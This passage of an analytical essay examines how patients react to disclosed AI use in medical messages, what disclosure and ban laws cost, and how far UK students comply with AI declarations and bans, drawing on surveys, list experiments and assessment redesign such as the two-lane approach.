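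Patients also know their own doctors, and an invented advertisement can't reproduce that. In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and many saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. This is also weak evidence, because people often misjudge how they would react. But it fits findings elsewhere that strangers judge AI use more harshly than people who have other reasons for trust.

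Two earlier experiments make the review exemption look more attractive to clinics. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports on 2,280 people who received identical medical advice, with only its supposed source varied. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they were told it came from AI or from a physician working with AI. Adding to the notice that a doctor checked the message may therefore not prevent this reaction, whereas AB 3030 doesn't require a notice if the message has been checked. If the advice is good, a notice that makes patients less likely to follow it could also harm their health.

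### Doctors who keep it to themselves

Disclosing AI use may also affect how a doctor's colleagues see her. Almog cites the study mentioned earlier, in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI. If a doctor records her AI use in a patient's file, any colleague who later opens the file can see it. Texas requires her to tell the patient, which she could do aloud, but many clinics will probably want written proof that she did.

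Some doctors will presumably not disclose their AI use, and others will use tools their hospital hasn't approved. How common this is among clinicians is uncertain. In an international survey of workers of all kinds by Gillespie and colleagues, two thirds of AI users whose employers banned generative AI admitted breaking the rules. Hospital staff might follow the rules more often because they take confidentiality seriously, or less often because they are so short of time.

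Unapproved AI tools raise a privacy problem for doctors that they don't raise for a journal author polishing her own prose. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally requires an AI company that handles patient records for a doctor to sign an agreement protecting them. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into the chatbot on her phone probably has no such agreement. Pierce quotes Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, warning that doctors should ask how a company uses patient data, since it may train its models on the data or sell it.

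This is a good reason for a hospital to ban particular tools but a poor reason to ban all AI. A tool built into the record system can log which drafts a doctor opened, how long she spent on each and what she changed, but the hospital can't inspect her AI use on her own phone. If a complete ban moves even some use from the built-in tool to personal phones, the hospital knows less about the AI use that remains, and the patients involved are less well protected. In the threshold model, an approved tool makes the honest option more valuable, so the hospital needs less enforcement to make honesty worthwhile.

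### What would a ban on diagnostic AI cost?

Forbidding AI in diagnosis would now mean giving up a large gain in accuracy. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

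Simulated cases leave out a lot, such as patients who forget to mention a symptom or are too frightened to describe it. Journals also choose cases for their difficulty, and a generalist would refer many of them to a specialist. Even so, a gap of 33 to 47 points is wide enough that some of it would remain after a large reduction for these limitations.

The study also did not test the arrangement most of these laws assume, in which a physician reviews the AI's answer. Suppose that on the very hard cases the physician wrongly rejects a fifth of the AI's correct answers and corrects a fifth of its wrong ones. With compulsory review, they would be right about 70% of the time, 13 points less than the AI working alone but still nearly twice as often as the physician working alone.

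The same arithmetic applies if a duty to notify patients discourages doctors from using the system. If fear of patients' reactions led doctors to leave it unused in one very hard case in ten, about 3 more patients in every 100 would get the wrong diagnosis. It is unknown whether Texas's law has any such effect. A drop of 0.09 points in satisfaction seems unlikely to deter many doctors, but the drop in willingness to make an appointment might worry a practice that is short of patients.

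The case for a ban is much stronger where the patient is vulnerable and no clinician sees the AI's answer. Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge whether advice is sound, and a mistake can be fatal. A disclosure notice does little to protect her, since she probably already knows that she is talking to a chatbot and may prefer it for that reason. Microsoft's results don't show that a chatbot is safe for such patients, because finding a diagnosis in a simulated case is a different skill from keeping a suicidal person safe over several weeks.

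However, a ban only protects people who would find something better without the chatbot. Many who turn to a therapy chatbot can't afford a therapist or face a long wait for one. If the law removes products sold as therapy, some of these people will use a general chatbot that was neither sold nor designed for that purpose. Vermont's exception for approved research at least lets researchers test whether a therapy product works.

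Utah instead withdraws human review in stages. In a pilot that began in 2026, a system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and the renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. In April the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that overseeing refills is a job for licensed practitioners. The state declined, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

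The early samples are small for the decisions that depend on them. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals without a mistake, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. Whether that is low enough depends on the drug and on how often doctors make the same mistake, but the reviews would at least provide evidence about the error rate, which neither a ban nor a disclosure notice does.

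### Does telling patients amount to consent?

The strongest argument for telling patients about AI use is their right to information relevant to their care, not their satisfaction. Cavalier and colleagues argue that this information includes the source of a message. They add that doctors already have more power than patients, and that hiding AI use would widen the gap. In their study, patients reacted to an unlabelled message much as they did to one labelled as human, which suggests that they assume a person wrote it unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that doesn't disclose an AI message leaves its patients with a false belief, even if the law allows it.

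One objection to disclosure is that notices soon become routine and nobody reads them. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. A link to a web page, perhaps among the check-in forms, could satisfy Texas's HB 149 and inform almost nobody. If every clinic uses AI for something, every patient gets the same notice and learns nothing about her own care.

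Some of the disagreement over disclosure comes from treating notice and consent as the same thing. Consent, unlike notice, requires that the patient can refuse. She can ask the doctor to take notes by hand instead of recording the consultation with AI, and she may have good reason to, since the recording sends her words to a company she may never have heard of. Illinois, Colorado and Maine require therapists to get agreement before AI records a session. From January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain and document informed consent before providing any service that involves AI. Louisiana and Rhode Island require notice when AI records or documents an ordinary medical visit.

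It is less clear what patients would be refusing when a doctor has read and corrected an AI draft. They could ask for a reply the doctor wrote without AI, which would probably take longer and, if the Duke results are any guide, please them less, though some would still want it. Cavalier and colleagues mention letting each patient choose whether to receive information about AI, which they call ethically reasonable but practically challenging. Patient portals already store preferences about emails and reminders, so adding this one might be manageable, and it would spare patients who don't want the notices.

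Clinics that give notice still have to choose the wording. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their participants to rank five versions, and "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" was the most common first choice, at 33%. That description is fair if Dr. T. wrote most of the message, but close to false if a chatbot wrote it and Dr. T. only glanced at it. The wording probably wouldn't satisfy AB 3030, because the law requires the notice to indicate that generative AI generated the message.

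## Do students obey declarations and bans in coursework and exams?

An examiner needs to know whether a student could have written an essay herself, whereas a patient mainly needs a message about her test results to be right, whoever wrote it. If the student wrote the essay at home, the examiner has to rely largely on her honesty. In an exam hall, an invigilator can take away the student's phone.

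Students don't follow either kind of rule reliably in unsupervised work. When King's Business School required an AI declaration, up to 74% of students didn't complete it, and indirect questioning suggests that about a fifth of UK undergraduates cheated with AI in 2023/24. Most students who use AI say they would obey a ban, though, and some avoid permitted uses for fear of being accused. Many universities are now changing their assessments as well as their rules.

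During the pandemic, many UK universities replaced traditional exams with 24-hour papers that students took at home, and some kept them, according to Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, an annual survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. A ban on AI in these papers is about as hard to enforce as one in coursework. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, found that almost all the undergraduates he surveyed often faced unsupervised online exams or essays.

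### What the 74% measures

Students at King's Business School, part of King's College London, have to attach a coversheet with a section about AI to their coursework. Chahna Gonsalves, a senior lecturer there, studied why so many didn't comply. Her paper, *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations*, is the usual source for a 74% figure, but people who cite it disagree about what the figure measures.

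- Kohli, in *Disclosure or Disarray?*, who interviewed Gonsalves, reports that 74% of the students who used AI did not declare it.
- Trinka's *Why students don’t disclose AI usage (and how faculty can address it)*, a software company's blog post, reports that up to 74% of students failed to complete the AI section, although they routinely filled in the rest of the form.
- The Centre for AI in Education's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026), from Loughborough University, reports that 74% of students failed to declare AI use where they had to.

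The second version is probably right, because a school can count blank sections on its coversheets but can't count the students who used AI and didn't declare it unless they admit it to a researcher. The 74% would then be a share of all students who handed in a form, whether or not they used AI, and "up to" suggests that it is the highest rate rather than the average.

Suppose 1,000 students hand in coversheets, 600 of them used AI, and 740 leave the AI section blank. If the 260 who completed it had all used AI, 43% of AI users obeyed the rule. If they were all non-users who wrote "none", no AI user did. So the 74% blank rate shows that the form wasn't working, but not how many students were hiding AI use.

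Trinka lists four reasons from the study: fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, enforcement that varied between courses, and the influence of other students. Gonsalves told Kohli that the school introduced the form around 2023 as an "exploratory step", when it didn't know how students were using AI. She doubts that declarations can protect academic integrity in the long run, because nobody can verify them and students have no strong reason to be truthful. She would prefer universities to state what AI use each task allows.

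An online form with a compulsory AI declaration would prevent missing declarations, as the compulsory section at ICLR 2027 seems to have done for researchers. But a student could write "I did not use AI", which, as a contributor to Times Higher Education points out, meets the requirement whether or not it is true.

### Asking twice

Two management courses at the London School of Economics (LSE) provide rare evidence of how many students' AI declarations are wrong. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025), in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses*, analysed declarations from 2023/24. On the operations management course, 17% of 219 students at first declared using AI for the assessment. When asked again, 55 of the 182 who had answered no changed their answer to yes, which raised the total to 42%.

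About 37 of the 92 students who eventually declared AI use, or 40%, therefore did so at the first request. The true rate was lower if any AI users answered no both times. In the second course, on simulations, 34% of 58 students declared AI use.

Many of the 55 may have been confused rather than dishonest. Grammarly, a writing assistant, was one of the two most popular tools on both courses, and some students declared MyBib, which generates references. A student who thought "AI" meant ChatGPT wouldn't have mentioned either. Being asked twice may also have made some students suspect their teacher knew something.

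Students who declared AI use didn't get significantly different grades from other students on either course. This is mildly reassuring for students who fear that declaring it will lose them marks, but if AI improved the work and markers penalized its use, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Students' fear of losing marks for using AI has some basis. In a study of 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area, some marked students down for suspected AI use even where the assessment permitted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use* (2025). The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews British universities, heard from students who were reluctant to declare even legitimate use. Its report *The Perfect Storm* (2026) describes students as facing two tests, one set by the rules and the other by the marker.

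In *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025) asked students why they don't disclose their AI use. They surveyed 97 college students who used chatbots for academic work, then interviewed 15 students who didn't always disclose it and nine teachers who had suspected students of hiding it. Only nine of the 97 always disclosed their use, and nine never did. Most of the rest said they disclosed it 30% to 70% of the time, and the average for the whole group was about half.

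Of the 88 who didn't always disclose, 54% thought others would judge them, 44% expected a penalty, 39% wanted an advantage over other students, and 37% felt they were cheating. Fifty-two of the 97 students were allowed to use AI in their coursework and only 18 were not, so much of the undisclosed use was probably permitted. Still, 61% of the 97 often or always reworked a chatbot's answers so they wouldn't look AI-generated.

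The sample came from mailing lists, Slack channels and word of mouth in the summer of 2024, so the percentages are rough. But they fit what British students told the higher education news site Wonkhe for *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which combined focus groups with a survey of 1,055 students. After one tutor encouraged AI use and another forbade it, one postgraduate had to sign a declaration of having used none, and said "you guys want us to lie to you". A languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect the marking. Wonkhe concludes that declarations penalize honest students and miss the heaviest users. Its interviews support the first claim, but the second is a reasonable guess.

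### What students say they would do under a ban

The largest recent British survey is more encouraging about bans. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and a colleague polled more than 6,000 students at seven universities. According to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026), 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they wouldn't use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Only 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden. Of all the students polled, 32% didn't use AI for their studies. These figures imply that about 22% of all the students use AI and didn't say they would keep it out of assessments if told to.

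In April, two of the researchers, Gow and Illingworth, had published less flattering early results in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (2026). More than 10% of students admitted using AI for all or most assessments even when told not to, and a further 20% sometimes did. If these are really shares of AI users, the total of just over 30% fits the later results, but the group of persistent rule-breakers is still about twice as large as in July. Gow and Illingworth compare this group with the 10% to 15% of students who, according to earlier research, pay someone else to do their work, known as contract cheating.

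Such answers have some value, since an anonymous student has little to gain by lying, though several of the magazine's readers thought them worthless. But it is easy to promise to obey a hypothetical ban, and students who routinely break the rules may not bother with a university survey about AI. In another anonymous survey, 22.5% of ICML peer reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it, while a detector found signs of AI in about half of the reviews.

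By contrast, 94% of the 1,054 full-time undergraduates HEPI surveyed in December 2025 said they had used generative AI to prepare assessed work. Much of the gap between this and the Edinburgh Napier result probably comes from HEPI's question, which listed possible uses and asked which ones students had ever tried. A student who had once asked a chatbot to explain a concept would count.

Most of that use may also have been allowed. The most common use was explaining concepts, at 61%. A quarter of the students had edited AI text and put it into their work, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% two years earlier. But 15% considered including it directly acceptable, so some of those who do it presumably see nothing wrong with it. The level was similar in a YouGov poll of 1,027 students in the summer of 2025, reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted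 work will go undetected’*. In that poll, 15% had used AI to create part of their graded work and 3% had used it to create a whole piece.

### Asking about cheating indirectly

Researchers can use a *list experiment* to measure cheating without any student having to admit it. They show one group several harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and ask only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same list plus "I used AI tools to cheat". The difference between the two averages gives the share who cheated. If the first group averages 2.50 true statements and the second 2.72, about 22% of the second group cheated.

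Newton used this method in August 2024 with paid volunteers from an online panel and estimated that 22% of UK undergraduates had cheated with AI in the previous academic year. Newton borrowed the design from an earlier experiment by Hung Manh Nguyen and Daisaku Goto. In May 2023 they questioned nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam, according to The Cheat Sheet's *AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted cheating with ChatGPT, but the list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%.

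Anonymity makes the estimates less precise. With 300 students in each group, and counts that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points either way. Newton recruited somewhat more students and estimated 22%, but the true figure could still easily be 10% or 35%. Like Nguyen and Goto, Newton also let the students decide what counted as cheating, so anyone who broke a rule without knowing or accepting it would have answered no.

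| Study | Students | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, 2023 | Vietnam | cheated with ChatGPT, asked directly | 9.6% |
| Nguyen and Goto, 2023 | Vietnam | cheated with ChatGPT, asked indirectly | 23.7% |
| Newton, 2023/24 | UK, second year and above | cheated with AI, asked indirectly | 22% |
| YouGov, 2025 | UK | created part of graded work with AI | 15% |
| HEPI, December 2025 | UK, full-time | put AI text directly into assessed work | 12% |
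| Edinburgh Napier, published 2026 | UK, AI users only | did not say they would obey a ban | 33% |

These figures measure different things, and the two oldest are from before chatbots became much better. Judging from all of them, probably between a tenth and a third of students break the rules.

In a 2024 University of Reading study, researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers in five undergraduate modules without warning the markers. The markers missed 94% of them, and the AI's work scored half a grade higher on average than that of real students. The 6% detection rate is far below the 50% that the ban needed in the earlier threshold model. Detectors and chatbots have both improved since then, and many universities choose not to use detectors.

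Students who obey seem to do so mostly for reasons other than fear of being caught. Those in Wonkhe's survey gave much more weight to ethics and to what they would learn than to the risk of detection. But students feel a duty to follow a rule only if they accept it. LSE students whom Litvinaite interviewed for *Academic Integrity and AI* agreed that academic integrity meant following the guidelines, yet felt no strong obligation to follow them strictly. Some cheated because they thought a rule got in the way of learning, or because they believed others were cheating.

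Enforcement may still matter for students who tend to excuse their own conduct. *AI's learning paradox*, by Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou, reports the survey mentioned earlier, in which this tendency predicted AI misconduct among 226 business postgraduates in the UK. The link was weaker among students who thought their university enforced its AI policy. Clear rules weakened it only if students also thought the rules were enforced. The survey measured perceptions at one moment, so it can't show that stricter enforcement would change anyone's behaviour.

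### Who holds back

In HEPI's survey, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier, and 21% mentioned that their institution banned or discouraged AI, down from 31%. The 42% includes both students who fear an accusation they would deserve, which is the fear a ban is meant to create, and students who fear a false one.

The students' own comments show that the second group exists. One student worried constantly that detection software would flag work written without AI. Another, in Wonkhe's *Additional analysis*, had chosen not to use AI but had given up semicolons for the same reason. Others told the QAA they knew people who added mistakes on purpose to make their writing look human. The fear of accusation therefore affects students who have nothing to declare, and it can make them write worse.

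Unclear rules discourage permitted uses too. One student in Wonkhe's focus groups emailed her department to ask whether she could use AI on an assignment and was referred to the academic integrity lead. The lead, who also ran the module, told her to ask the academic integrity lead. She stayed up all night and did the work without AI. Another student couldn't find out whether AI transcription was allowed for a dissertation, left the material out, and missed a distinction as a result.

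Princeton students told a university official that they were afraid of "accidentally using AI", according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* An opinion piece from the Chartered ABS, which represents British business schools, argues that only an outright ban would remove the grey areas, but that it would be impractical to enforce and would stop students learning to use AI.

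Caution about AI use varies with students' backgrounds. In Wonkhe's survey, students on means-tested funding were 9 percentage points less likely than others to use AI on assessed work. They reported almost no cases of using AI in ways they weren't sure were acceptable, while privately educated students were much more likely to have done so. When deciding how to use AI, 85% of students from lower-occupation backgrounds considered the assignment guidelines, compared with 61% of those from professional and managerial families. 79% of privately educated students would feel confident explaining their AI use to a tutor, compared with 60% of those from state schools and further education colleges. This last gap matters under a disclosure rule because declaring AI use can lead to that conversation.

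Not all the differences point the same way. Students on means-tested funding were more likely than others to find the rules completely clear (38% against 28%), but students who were the first in their family to attend university were less likely to. Some of these subgroups must be small in a sample of 1,055, so individual gaps could be due to chance. HEPI's separate sample supports the general pattern, since 59% of students from better-off households had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner had a manual job or was unemployed.

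The gap between men and women was the largest in Wonkhe's data, at more than 20 points. Women made up 74% of the students who didn't use AI for assessment but worried that this put them at a disadvantage. Some of these women avoided AI for moral reasons or to keep their own skills, so a clearer rule wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

Students working in a second language use AI more, so they have more to lose from a strict rule. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, 32% of non-native English speakers used AI daily and 34% weekly. Staff and students told the QAA that international students were also more likely to face accusations and suffered worse consequences. Government Technology reports that some students in the United States have lost their visas after being accused of cheating with AI.

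A complete ban would also remove help that some disabled students say they can't get elsewhere. Students with dyslexia or ADHD told Wonkhe that AI helped them start a project or organize their ideas, often better than any formal adjustment. One said her university's main offer was a two-week extension, which left her working on last semester's assignments during the next.

### Changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that universities are relying on the wrong kind of measure. They call a change *discursive* if it consists only of instructions that students can ignore, such as telling them not to use AI on an essay or asking them to declare it. The success of such a change "depends entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance", as quoted by Duke Kunshan University. A *structural* change alters the task itself, for example by having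 students write the essay in a supervised room.

Corbin and colleagues mainly criticise the "traffic light" scheme, in which a red, amber or green label shows how much AI use a task allows. Real red lights work partly because the police can fine drivers who ignore them. The labels suggest similar enforcement but have none behind them, which Corbin and colleagues call an "enforcement illusion". Teachers who believe the labels work may go on trusting marks that no longer show what students can do.

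The evidence above mostly supports them, but their distinction is too sharp. If two thirds of AI users really would obey a ban, instructions would still prevent much AI use, though they can't guarantee that any individual grade was earned without it, and they put the honest majority at a disadvantage. Clear instructions also help students who want to comply, like the one who couldn't find out who was in charge of the rules.

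A structural change, such as adding an exam, can also alter how students use AI at home. Wonkhe describes a maths student who did her own coursework because she knew she would face an exam on similar material a few months later. A computing student at the same university, whose module had no exam, had used AI to write an assignment on "autopilot" and hadn't done well. A biomedical science student said she did both. If an exam was coming, she had AI explain the material and quiz her until she could manage alone, but if there was only coursework, she just wanted to finish it.

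This evidence comes from a few students' self-reports, and maths differs from computing in other ways. Still, the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on catching anyone. The exam makes an AI-written assignment less valuable to the student because she still has to learn the material afterwards, and in the threshold model that lowers the value of hiding AI use.

### Two tracks

The University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach builds on this idea. The first lane is secured assessments, which students take under supervision to establish what they can do themselves. The second is open assessments, in which students may use AI and teachers help them use it well. *Talk is cheap* favours this approach, which Danny Liu, one of the paper's three writers, helped to develop.

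Declarations should be easier in the open lane, where AI use is allowed and students have less reason to hide it. A teacher who reads an honest account can also give better advice, and nobody has to enforce a distinction between polishing and drafting with AI.

Combining the marks is the hard part. Suppose the open work counts for 60% of a module and the secured work for 40%. A student who gets 75 on the open work with heavy help from AI and 35 in the supervised exam averages 59. At most British universities, 35 is a fail and 59 is a lower second. The student would pass the module despite failing the only part the university can vouch for, so the design works only if students must also pass the secured part separately.

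The QAA found two-lane models mostly in policies and guidance rather than in practice, while coversheet declarations had become nearly routine. Carrigan (2026) is sympathetic to structural change but worries that it will be so slow and underfunded that trust in degrees could collapse first. He therefore wants universities to keep using instructions in the meantime, without letting them crowd out redesign.

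Some professional bodies have moved faster. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, began letting candidates take exams at home under remote supervision after the pandemic started, and ended this for nearly everyone in March 2026. A webcam may not show a phone propped up behind the laptop. An accountancy body also has more reason than a university to require a test centre, because it may know a candidate mainly through a few exam results, which employers and the public then rely on, whereas a university sees a student's work over several years. Requiring a test centre disadvantages candidates who live far from one, or who have caring duties or a disability that makes travel hard.

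### What supervision costs and what it misses

Universities would find it hard to make the same move. Staff told the QAA that they struggled to find rooms for large in-person exams and time to question students about their work. If two examiners together question each of 300 students for 20 minutes, one module takes 200 hours of staff time, not including marking the written work.

Questioning a random one in five students would take less time, 40 hours for the same module. If the questions expose 80% of students who don't understand the work they submit, such a student has a 16% chance of being caught on each assignment and a 75% chance of being caught at least once over eight. That is a much stronger deterrent than the 6% in the Reading test, provided that students know about the questioning beforehand.

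An oral exam tests whether a student understands the material, not whether she obeyed the rules. A student who broke the ban and then learned the material would pass, which may be acceptable if the grade is meant to show what she knows. Falsely accusing a student who obeyed the ban is a more worrying error. In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of students sometimes handed in work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources, a habit that focus group members had noticed long before AI. An examiner who treated a poor answer as proof of AI use would therefore accuse many students who hadn't used it.

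Some students also explain themselves badly under pressure. A mature student told Wonkhe that an interview-style assessment had distressed many in her class and hadn't reflected what she knew, because she expresses herself better on paper. Another, who has social anxiety and depression, wanted presentations to count alongside other work because she performs worse on some days. Universities can offer adjustments, such as written questions in a quiet room, but these take more staff time.

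Requiring drafts and notes is an alternative to exams, but marking a portfolio takes longer than marking an essay. One member of staff described a "ripple of fear" at the prospect of 70 pages of evidence. Students told the QAA that such assessments could feel like a check on whether they had cheated.

Timed exams also measure a narrow range of abilities. Students in Wonkhe's study complained that closed-book exams reward cramming, and 23% of those on means-tested funding raised concerns about exams and memory, compared with 16% of others. A three-hour exam can't show whether students can find sources, abandon a bad idea weeks into a project, or improve a draft after criticism. It also can't show how well they use AI unless the exam provides it, and 68% of the students HEPI surveyed think that skill is essential.

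The dissertation is the hardest case, because nobody can supervise a student for six months. Doctoral students have long written a thesis alone and then defended it in front of examiners. A university could do the same for undergraduate dissertations, since each student usually writes only one, but doing it for every essay would cost far more.
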